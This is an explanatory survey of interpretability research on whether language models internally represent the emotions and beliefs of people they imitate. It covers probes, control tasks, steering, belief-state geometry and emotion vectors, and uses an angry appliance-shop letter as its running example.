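# Do generative models of human behavior internally represent the mental states they imitate?

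## What would count as representing a mental state, and how can one check?

A generative model of human behavior is a neural network that learns to continue recordings of people, whether text, speech or video. Much of what people write, say and do comes from their mental states, which include emotions, beliefs, intentions and other conditions that help explain their actions. A letter or video records what someone wrote or did, but not the anger or mistaken belief behind it. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, want to know whether these models represent such states internally or use only the words, sounds and situations that usually accompany them. This is a separate question from whether the models feel anything.

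A language model is given the start of an invented letter to an appliance shop: "I am sick of your excuses. This is the third time I have written about the washing machine, and your engineer has missed every appointment. I want". The model will probably continue with a demand for a refund, and it could produce that demand in several ways. It might represent only the angry words and the situation, such as "sick of your excuses" and the missed appointments. These are surface correlates of anger, features that usually accompany the state but don't represent it, and letters full of them tend to end in demands. The model might instead represent the general concept of anger, with something internal that responds alike to shouting, slammed doors and the dictionary entry for "rage", where nobody is angry. Or it might represent the fact that the writer of this letter is angry.

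Small edits can help distinguish these possibilities. In "My husband is sick of your excuses, but I know these things happen", the angry words remain and the concept of anger still applies, but the husband is angry and the writer is calm. In "I must congratulate you on a fourth missed appointment", the writer is still angry but uses no angry words. A model that tracked only words should get at least one of these edits wrong. But it might get both right if it had memorized enough letters, so the output alone rarely settles the question, and researchers look inside the model.

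### How a language model produces the next word

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example in which a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, and in current models it contains thousands of numbers.

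In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feed-forward network then works on each token position separately. Both add their results to a running total at that position, called the residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the effect with the word "bat". The numbers representing it may at first encode features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. In the letter, attention heads could carry information from "sick" and "excuses" to the final "want".

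*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that the model computes its prediction only from the last layer's activation at the last token. Any information that affects the next word must therefore reach that activation. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

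Developers train a base model by giving a network the beginning of a passage, having it predict the next token, and adjusting its parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. They repeat this over a large part of the internet. Post-training, partly on people's ratings of the model's answers, then turns the base model into an assistant. The prediction task doesn't require anyone to label passages as angry. If the network forms a representation of anger while learning to predict text, it does so because the representation helped with prediction or was a by-product of something that did.

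### Reading a state out with a probe

Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 letters, half from angry writers and half from calm ones, runs each through the model, and saves a middle layer's activation *h* at the last token. A probe is a separate, simple classifier that predicts the label from *h* alone. It is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, and outputs "angry" when the sum is above zero. The researcher fits the weights on some of the letters and tests the probe on the rest.

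A good score shows that the activations carry information about the label. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this exact with mutual information:

*I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)*

Here *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the label *Z* before seeing the activation, and *H(Z | h)* is the uncertainty after seeing it. A probe's expected loss (its cross-entropy, which measures how poorly its probabilities predict the labels) cannot be lower than *H(Z | h)*. If half the letters are angry, *H(Z)* is one bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.7 bits about whether the letter is angry.

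This shows less than it seems to, because the letter itself contains at least as much information about the anger. Processing cannot create information about the input, as *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) notes in a review of how several fields use the word "representation", but it can make that information more usable. The signal leaving the retina, for example, already contains the identity of the object in view, but later stages of the visual system have to unpack it. Similarly, a powerful enough probe could find the anger in the raw text. It might even find it in a network with random weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, cites several studies in which probes could extract a significant amount of information from random features. This is the reason for preferring linear probes, since if a weighted sum of the model's activations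 is enough to recover the anger, the model has already done most of the unpacking.

Researchers can measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe and how much from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then trained the same kinds of probes on a control task. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but their selectivity, the difference between the real and control scores, was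 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear probe.

To apply this to emotion, suppose two probes sort letters into six emotions, and both score 90%. As a control, the researcher assigns each product in the shop's catalog a random emotion, so that every letter about kettles is labeled fear and every letter about washing machines joy, and retrains both probes on those labels. The first probe scores 85%. It can learn almost any labeling that can be worked out from the activations, so its 90% on real emotions is weak evidence about how the model organizes emotion. The second probe scores only 40%. It has little capacity to memorize arbitrary labels, so its 90% probably depends much more on how the activations already organize emotions.

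The choice of products was a judgment call, which is a known weakness of control tasks. Belinkov remarks that they suit properties of single words but are less clearly extendable to whole sentences. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also object that the original control task is not much like language, because it gives each word one fixed tag, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English. Newer work designs the control around the most worrying confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations along a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe might only be reading position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among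 activations at the same position. The real probes still score higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. The equivalent for anger would be to shuffle the labels among letters with the same complaint.

A selective probe can still detect something other than the emotion. If the angry letters in the collection all say "sick of", a linear probe that detects that phrase will easily pass the catalog control. The control's arbitrary labels can show that a probe is memorizing, but not that it is relying on words that happen to predict the emotion in the dataset.

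### Changing activations to see what the model uses

The more serious criticism in Belinkov's review is that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use. Researchers train the probe on the activations of an already trained model, and the probe's score doesn't depend on what the model goes on to predict. Belinkov describes a study in which Elazar and colleagues deleted properties such as part of speech by repeatedly fitting linear probes and removing the directions they found. Deleting a property that probes decoded well did not necessarily hurt the model's performance much. Giulianelli and colleagues got a more encouraging result for subject-verb agreement. When they shifted activations in the direction a probe indicated, the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement. Models therefore use some of the information that probes can decode but not all of it, and researchers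 can find out which only by intervening on the model.

Steering is the simplest intervention. The researcher averages the activations of angry letters, subtracts the average for calm letters, and obtains a direction *v*. While the model writes, the researcher adds that direction at some strength *α*:

*h′ = h + αv*

The emotion vectors in studies of language models are directions of this general kind, computed from text about characters who feel a given emotion. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) also lists methods that find a direction by optimizing it against scored outputs and methods that discover one without labels.

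If the letters come out angrier, the direction can influence anger in the output, but that doesn't seem enough to show that the network uses it to make decisions. A direction built from angry and calm letters also contains everything else that separates the two sets, including swearing, and a push toward swearing would make the output look angrier too. A strong push may also move the activations somewhere that ordinary text never takes them, and the effect would then be weak evidence about how the model normally works. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, do take predictable changes of this sort as confirmation that the network uses the representation to make decisions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treat a change in behavior as a much weaker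 finding than an identified mechanism. A useful companion test is ablation, which means removing the direction to see whether the behavior suffers.

Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on two letters that differ in one respect, say "I am furious with your engineer" and "I am delighted with your engineer", then copies the activation at one layer and position of the angry run into the same place in the happy run. If the continuation turns angry, that activation carried the difference. Repeating this across layers, positions and attention heads traces how the information travels through the model. Because the copied activation comes from a real text, the researcher doesn't risk setting the intervention's strength too high. But a patch is only as specific as the pair of letters. These two differ by one word, so a patch near that word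 may transfer only information about the word "furious", not about the writer's anger.

Editing activations is an easier way to test for grammar than for mental states. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, changing the activation for "People" from plural to singular should make "is" more probable than "are". A customer's anger is harder to test for because it doesn't have to make any particular word more probable.

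Sparse autoencoders start from the other end, with no emotion in mind. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

*h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …*

Almost all of the coefficients *a* are zero for any given token. Each direction *d* is a feature, which researchers name by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature that responds to angry letters in many different wordings would be decent evidence that the model has its own category for anger, because the autoencoder, unlike a probe, isn't trained to find a property chosen in advance. But the name remains an interpretation until someone tests it by steering or ablating the feature. Barez and colleagues note that features can duplicate one another, that one concept can split across several features, and that a narrow feature can absorb cases that belong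 to a broader one. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also yield a different set of features. Because of these problems, failing to find an "anger" feature is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent anger.

### Standards for calling something a representation

In machine learning, "representation" often means any activation. Baker and colleagues distinguish three readings of the word. On the loosest, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter reading requires the information to be useful and in a usable format, which is roughly what a linear probe checks. The strictest requires the system to use the information. The three readings serve different research purposes, and Baker and colleagues decline to rank them. For the angry letter, however, the loosest reading is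 too weak to be interesting, because every activation that retains the words "sick of your excuses" would qualify as a representation of anger.

Harding sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, and turns each into an experiment. The first is that the activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe establishes. The second is that the system uses that information for its task. This can be tested by changing the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain of the property, then checking whether the output gets worse. The probes stand in for the system's later layers, and the change has to affect every plausible probe because nobody knows how those layers decode the information. The change must also leave other properties alone. If removing information about anger also disrupts the grammar, worse output doesn't show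 that the system was using the information about anger.

Harding's remaining condition is that the activation could, in principle, misrepresent the property. To test this, researchers push the activation toward the correct value and look for an improvement. Suppose a model answers the sarcastic letter about the fourth missed appointment with warm thanks for the kind words. If a push toward "angry" turns the thanks into an apology, the original activation misrepresented the writer's state. Such errors are especially informative about mental states because they show that the model's reply depended on a mistaken representation of a person. Harding states explicitly that this is a thin sense of representation, which applies to components of a system. A component can represent the customer's anger without the model being angry or believing anything in the way a person does.

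Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with much of this but finds it too closely tied to single tasks. A map of Toronto should help its owner get from any point in the city to any other, and a representation should likewise support behavior across all the situations it bears on. This is surely right for mental states, since a signal that affects refund demands but nothing else an angry person does would be a strange candidate for a representation of anger. Yetman also drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that the same map can produce reliable success or reliable failure depending on how its owner reads it. Yetman points out that someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map is using it, but not as a map. Similarly, if steering with an "anger" direction merely makes the text shorter or more garbled, that effect doesn't show that the direction represents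 anger.

Even when an internal state has the right sort of effect, it can be unclear what the state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, but according to Baker and colleagues, they still disagree about exactly what the region represents. Similarly, a direction that drives angry replies could represent anger, insult or having a grievance.

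Herrmann and Levinstein give the most detailed checklist for when an internal state should count as a model's own belief, meaning that it marks which claims are true. How a model represents a customer is a different question, but their four criteria apply well to it too. Each criterion is a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires that the decoded values be mostly right where the model should know the answer. Accuracy alone is not enough, because in any usable dataset truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that separated true from false statements with impressive accuracy. But when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about chance, which showed that the probes had not been detecting truth. Accuracy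 is harder to check for emotion, because a label on a real letter records what an annotator thought the writer felt.

Coherence requires consistent readings across paraphrases and logical combinations. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. There is some evidence that representations of truth don't meet this requirement, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Use requires that the representation affect the model's output as a belief would. If one pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, a model advising someone about to walk into the rain should stop recommending an umbrella.

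### Four tests for a mental state

Harding's conditions and Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria overlap heavily, and together they yield three questions to ask of any study of mental states in a model: whether the model contains information about the state, whether that information tracks the state itself, and whether the model uses it. A model can contain information that tracks a state without using it. If a model uses a signal that doesn't track the state itself, the signal is probably a surface correlate. The criteria leave out a fourth question, which is whose state is represented. Unlike the truth of a claim or the grammatical number of a noun, anger belongs to a person, and a text can contain several people.

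1. Can the state be read out? A simple probe should recover it from the activations, well above its score on a suitable control task and above what it gets from a randomized model. An autoencoder feature found without labels is an alternative.

2. Does the reading survive when the words and the situation change? A probe fitted on furious letters about washing machines should also work on the icily polite one, and on a quarrel between neighbors. It should stay quiet when the angry words appear in a calm letter. This is where the truth probes failed.

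3. Does the model use it? Adding, removing or swapping the state should change the continuation in ways that make sense for that state, across more than one task, and should leave grammar and topic intact. An angry customer might threaten to leave, refuse a voucher or misread an apology, and a good intervention should shift such things together.

4. Is it attached to the right person? When the husband is furious and the wife is calm, the model should hold anger for him and not for her, and exchanging their roles should exchange the readings. For beliefs, the model must also keep a character's view apart from the facts, which is the point of false-belief tasks. A general concept of anger, active somewhere in the network because the letter mentions anger, can pass the other three tests and fail this one.

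## Does predicting behavior well require a model of the mind behind it?

Representing a writer's anger should help a model predict text. When a customer writes an angry letter about a washing machine, the anger shapes the rest of the letter as well as the opening, including the threat to take their business elsewhere and the cold sign-off. A model that infers the customer's mood from the opening lines should therefore predict the rest better.

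### Inferring the author from the text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) develops this argument in detail. People have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and write a text to carry it out, but the training data contain only the texts. These texts constantly contradict one another, but each usually comes from one person with one set of beliefs. Someone who has just written "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" probably holds other unusual beliefs, and predicting the rest of the document well requires guessing which.

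Andreas claims that current models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, or of other people in the text. Andreas also claims that these representations affect what the model writes in the way that the author's own states affect what the author writes. The two claims correspond roughly to two of the tests for a mental state: whether researchers can read the state out and whether the model uses it.

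Andreas invented an encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article had a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for one type of author, its output matched that type's beliefs 89% of the time. The network had no consistent set of beliefs of its own, since the articles it generated contradicted one another. But an author's beliefs here are just the list of propositions the article draws on, so the experiment can't distinguish a representation of the author's beliefs from a representation of the kind of article.

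The evidence Andreas surveys from real text has similar gaps. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one neuron that predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron high or low controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote, but the neuron might track either the reviewer's attitude or words of praise. Li and colleagues found that language models encode the condition of objects in a text, such as whether a beaker is empty. When they edited this encoding to "empty", the model never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out. This is good evidence that the model uses the information, but the information is about the scene, not anyone's mental state. Lin and colleagues tested a model on questions that people often get wrong. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers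 from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. This suggests that the model adjusts to the kind of author it is imitating, though nobody looked inside it. Andreas says that such results cover narrow aspects of belief and intention.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, an essay from the AI safety community, Yudkowsky (2023) goes further and argues that assigning a high probability to what a person actually says next is harder than producing something they might plausibly say. Someone asked for random words can easily say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", but giving "mongo" even a 20% chance in advance would take detailed knowledge of the speaker. Predicting spelling mistakes likewise requires knowing which ones a particular writer makes. The prediction task therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, and Yudkowsky concludes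 that a network trained on it would probably not think as people do.

Some readers of the essay objected that it describes the training task but reveals little about the resulting network. The objection is fair, because a task can reward a perfect model of the speaker's mind even if no network comes close to having one. The strength of the reward matters as much as whether it exists.

### A speaker with two moods

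A small example shows what information the best possible predictor needs. A colleague answers "How are you?" once per turn, saying "fine" with probability 0.8 when calm and 0.3 when angry. The colleague's mood stays the same from one turn to the next with probability 0.9. The listener knows these numbers but never observes the mood. This is a hidden Markov model, a process in which an unseen state changes at random and produces visible symbols.

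Suppose the listener starts with even odds and hears something other than "fine". An angry colleague gives such an answer with probability 0.7 and a calm one with probability 0.2, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the colleague is angry is

*(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.78*

The mood may change before the next turn, which brings the chance of anger then to

*0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.1 = 0.72*

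and the chance of hearing "fine" to

*0.28 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.44*

Before the colleague said anything, it was 0.55.

The best prediction depends on the listener's estimate of the mood, not on the mood itself. A listener who decided that the colleague was angry would put the chance of "fine" at 0.35, which is too low on average because the colleague might be calm. The listener needs to remember only the estimate. After three bad answers followed by a "fine", the chance of another "fine" is 0.48, compared with 0.72 after four "fines" in a row. A listener who remembered only the last answer would predict 0.64 in both cases.

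Suppose the colleague can also be tired, and that tiredness produces "fine" exactly as often as anger and comes and goes in the same way. Telling the two apart would not help the listener predict the answers, and training on those answers would not favor a network that did so. If tiredness always lifted after one turn, the distinction would matter, because the two moods would give the same odds for the next answer but different odds for the one after that. So the best predictor has to separate two histories only if they give different odds for later answers. Real anger and real tiredness affect people's writing in so many different ways that training on the whole internet should favor a model that separates them. But resentment that never shows in anyone's writing would make no difference to prediction.

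### Belief states inside trained transformers

Researchers call the listener's estimate of the colleague's hidden mood a belief state. The term refers to the predictor's estimate, not the colleague's own beliefs. With two possible moods, every belief state is a point on a line from "certainly calm" to "certainly angry". With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one mood. The points reachable from different histories can form an intricate pattern, which researchers can look for in a network.

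Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences of three letters from a process with three hidden states. They calculated the correct belief state for every input. Plotted in a triangle, these belief states form a fractal. They then fitted a linear map from the network's 64-number residual stream to the belief states. The fractal appeared in the mapped activations and became sharper during training. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among inputs, the pattern collapsed to a blob at the center, so the linear map alone did not produce the fractal.

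This process and the mood example share a weakness. In the mood example, the chance of "fine" is always 0.8 minus half the current chance of anger, so a linear probe that recovers one also recovers the other and can't show whether a network represents the mood or only the next word. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give identical odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between the true belief states closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (0.31). The network's internal states thus preserved distinctions that affect only later bits, though the researchers had to combine all its layers to find them. They did not test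 whether the network used this information.

Later work has begun to fill that gap. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows that attention heads carry out a constrained version of the updating in parallel. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. A joint estimate would need 242 dimensions, but the transformer kept five separate estimates in about 10. A language model that did the same could track a writer's mood and the topic of the letter separately.

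*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on pairs of simulated agents that react to each other, which is the closest case here to several people in one text. Linear probes recovered each agent's belief state separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the network's estimate for one agent with the estimate from a different sequence moved the predictions about 98% of the way to where they should have gone. This is encouraging for the test of attaching a state to the right person, although steering worked less well on some of the other processes studied. The paper also proves that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents reacting to each other, so finding two "agents" inside a network doesn't show that two people produced its data.

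### From toy processes to language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in ordinary language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models 20,000-token sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Changing the activations to represent a different belief state shifted the models' predictions to match, while inserting a random one did not. The models had therefore learned an unfamiliar process from the prompt alone and were estimating its hidden state. Some of the effect may still come from the next-letter odds, since these are part of every belief state. In four representative cases, the main model's predictions were also no better than those of a predictor that uses only the last 4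 to 11 letters.

Strings of letters are very different from the text people write. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to human writing. A language model wrote ordinary text while software steered it along one of eight sparse autoencoder directions arranged in a ring, moving to a neighboring direction about every 20 tokens. A small transformer trained on the text identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. The transformer's fit to that observer's belief states had an R² of 0.49.

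A control transformer, trained on text in which the steering jumped between directions at random, still reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring text. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the eight styles, and little from knowing how one state leads to the next. Similarly, a model could easily recognize angry prose without having learned much about how people get angry or calm down. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) finds running estimates of how happy or sad a real story is, but these concern the story's tone rather than the hidden mood of someone in it.

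### The octopus, the shortcut and the lack of space

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable that carries messages between two people. It learns the patterns in the messages but never sees the world the two people share, and Bender and Koller hold that meaning depends on that world and on what the speakers intend. The octopus might learn that "sick of" tends to come before a demand without knowing what anger is.

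Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turn part of this worry into mathematics. They split the uncertainty that an utterance *U* leaves about the intended meaning *M* into two parts:

*H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)*

The first part remains even for a listener who knows the context *C*, while knowing *C* would remove the second. A representation computed from the utterance alone can't remove either part, however much text the model has read. They calculated that for about 900,000 lines of Mandarin TV subtitles, a fifth of which leave out the pronoun, nobody could recover the intended pronoun from the line alone more than about 93% of the time. The models they tested did little better than a simple rule that guesses "I" whenever the pronoun is missing, which is right 85% of the time.

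Accuracy is limited in the mood example too. After one "fine" from even odds, the chance of anger is 0.27, so a listener who guesses "calm" will be wrong 27% of the time and can't improve with practice. This doesn't count against the argument from prediction, because the best predictor needs only the right probability of anger, which is 0.27. Longer texts also supply some of the missing context. The octopus argument has more force against the claim that a text-only model understands anger than against the claim that it represents anger, because an internal state can meet Harding's thin standard for representation without any such understanding. Bender and Koller ask for more than this standard requires, and probing a model won't settle whether they are right to do so.

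Shortcuts seem to be a more serious problem. In the mood example, a listener who ignores the past has 0.993 bits of uncertainty per answer. Remembering the last answer reduces this to 0.963, the last two to 0.952 and the last three to 0.947. A table with eight entries, one for each possible run of three answers, therefore gets most of the available benefit without explicitly estimating mood. Shortcuts are even easier to find with real writers, since angry people tend to use angry words. Representing the anger itself helps when the words are misleading, as in the sarcastic letter, or when the same mood affects many kinds of behavior that a table would have to list separately. How often that happens in the training data is an empirical question.

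Networks also have limited capacity. Shai and colleagues expect that the full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress it. The 2026 experiments on factored representations suggest that compression could lose information about how parts of the belief state are related. Early in training, the transformers tracked the hidden processes separately, even when the processes were linked and tracking them separately made predictions worse. A model might similarly represent a writer's mood and the writer's opinion of the reader but lose the connection between them.

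### Representing a character's state without being in it

A model can estimate that the writer of a letter is angry without being angry itself. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays someone well enough to reproduce that person's mistakes without being equally prone to them. In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) similarly suggest describing a chat model as playing a character, so that words like "believes" and "wants" apply to the character.

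They add that a model, unlike most actors, need not have settled on one character. In twenty questions, a person chooses an object before answering questions about it, but a model can answer without having chosen one. If the player asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

The same thing happens if a model writes the colleague's lines in the mood example. After the first bad answer, the chance of anger on the next turn is 0.72, and the software picks the next answer at random from the model's probabilities. The chance of anger on the turn after that falls to 0.49 if it picks "fine" and rises to 0.82 if it picks anything else. The character has no fixed mood beforehand and becomes calmer or angrier as the software picks the words. Andreas makes the same point about authors, whose beliefs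 enter a generated text one sampled word at a time.

The argument from prediction gives a reason to expect that a model represents what characters probably feel, but no reason to expect that the model feels it. The argument applies most directly to base models, because post-training rewards answers that people rate highly rather than accurate predictions of what some person would have written. Post-training may also tie the model much more closely to one character. The role-play account describes chat models but doesn't predict how the assistant character's states affect what the model does.

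### What the mathematics leaves open

Recurrent networks carry a single running state from word to word, and researchers have proved that the best possible prediction requires this state to hold everything in the past that bears on the future. For transformers, Shai and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis that their experiments support. The theory also doesn't require a format that a linear probe can read. They mention a hand-built transformer that solves the two-random-bits task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Researchers had to examine trained networks to find that they do use a linear format.

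The theory also doesn't imply that a network's internal states will match the mental states people have names for. Infinitely many hidden processes can generate exactly the same text, and training on that text doesn't favor the one a psychologist would choose. The network might divide what people call anger into several states, or merge it with having a grievance.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a language model for belief states on ordinary web text without deciding in advance what they would be about. The search found 13 groups of features with a suitable triangular or similar shape. In five of them, a point's position in the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Steering also gave a clear result in only one of those five, which seems to track grammatical person, roughly whether a text is about "I", "you" or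 "they". The other candidates mostly concerned grammar and formality, and none was a mental state. But the search covered one layer of one model, so it is only weak evidence that such states are missing.

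## What do language models encode about emotion?

Levinson's search found no mental states, but it didn't target any in particular. Researchers who looked specifically for emotion have found much more. They began with sentiment, the difference between positive and negative. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a sentiment neuron in a network trained on Amazon reviews. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes later work, including a 2023 finding by Tigges and colleagues that transformers represent sentiment along a direction in the residual stream, and that this direction affects the output. Some of the information is located at tokens with no emotional content, such as punctuation and names. In the washing-machine letter, the period after a complaint might therefore carry information about the customer's attitude.

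A scale from positive to negative isn't enough to predict how an emotional letter continues, because fear, grief and anger are all negative, yet people who feel them write very different things.

### How to make an emotion vector

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model made by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work. They had the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion, such as "calm" or "desperate". The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 in total.

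They then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream. For each story they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, since by then the emotion should be apparent. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion to get *mₑ*, and subtracted the average over all emotions, *m*:

*vₑ = mₑ − m*

The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the subtraction should cancel most of the effect of topic. It also cancels whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction by Claude. This leaves the difference between stories about desperation and stories about emotions in general.

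The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the main directions along which those activations varied, taking enough of them to account for half the variance. They removed these directions, the columns of a matrix *N*, from each vector:

*vₑ′ = vₑ − NNᵀvₑ*

Projecting a token's activation onto the finished vector gives the token a score for that emotion. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

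Sofroniew and colleagues say that their findings hold without the cleaning step, but cleaning can matter a great deal in smaller models. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used Reddit comments with emotion labels to build similar vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. In the smaller model, a comment with a given emotion scored higher than one without it 62% of the time before cleaning and 88% after, averaged over layers and emotions. Random scores would give 50%.

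Hollowell generated a new set of stories with the same prompt and model, and read 300 of them. The intended emotion was clear in 298, and none of the 300 used the emotion's name. The vector for desperation therefore probably doesn't just detect the word "desperate", but it could still be detecting details such as begging, sweating and unpaid bills.

### When the words stay the same

Sofroniew and colleagues looked at which words each vector makes more probable. The "desperate" vector favors "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector favors "grief", "tears" and "lonely". They also wrote 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as messages from a parent whose daughter has just taken her first steps and an unemployed person with an eviction notice. The matching vectors generally activated. The "loving" vector activated on all 12 messages. The researchers connect this with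 the tendency of the Assistant, the character the model plays, to answer sympathetically.

These messages still contain many words associated with particular emotions. A better test changes only a number. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a common painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. At the digit that differs, early layers show no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, the "terrified" vector responds more strongly to the larger dose, and the difference is largest just before the Assistant's reply. Detecting frightening words couldn't produce this result, because both prompts contain the same words.

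But nobody in this conversation is terrified, and the user is happy. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the signal as the model's assessment of the situation, and a vector for danger would behave the same way. The test therefore rules out the possibility that the vectors track only the words, but not that they track the situation. Researchers disagree about how much of the vectors' effect on behavior comes from situations.

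Negation gave a similar pattern across layers. In early layers, the score at the emotion word is about the same whether a user reports feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, the score drops to nearly zero when the user reports not feeling it. In another pair of prompts, a user describes a marriage as going through a "really hard" or "really good" time, then announces an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers treat the party almost identically in both prompts, while later layers distinguish the two. Early layers therefore seem to register the emotional tone of individual words, and later layers what the words mean in context. Understanding the washing-machine letter, in which the writer congratulates the shop on a fourth missed appointment, takes roughly the same ability, although sarcasm is harder than negation.

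### A map of emotions

Psychologists often arrange emotions along two dimensions, valence (pleasant to unpleasant) and arousal (intense to mild). Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which their 171 emotion vectors differ most. The first direction (26% of the variance) runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second (15%) separates serene or reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. People had rated 45 of the same emotions in an earlier study. Their pleasantness ratings correlated with the first direction (*r* = 0.81) and their arousal ratings with the second (*r* = 0.66).

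The researchers don't find this particularly surprising. They expect that a similar structure might be found with a much simpler model of the stories, or even of the emotion words alone. Hollowell's replication, which used Google's open base model Gemma 2 27B, provides a way to check. Two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, the correlations with the same human ratings were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell then repeated the analysis with the model's word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for tokens before any layer has run. The correlation for valence was still 0.48, and the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" were already almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction.

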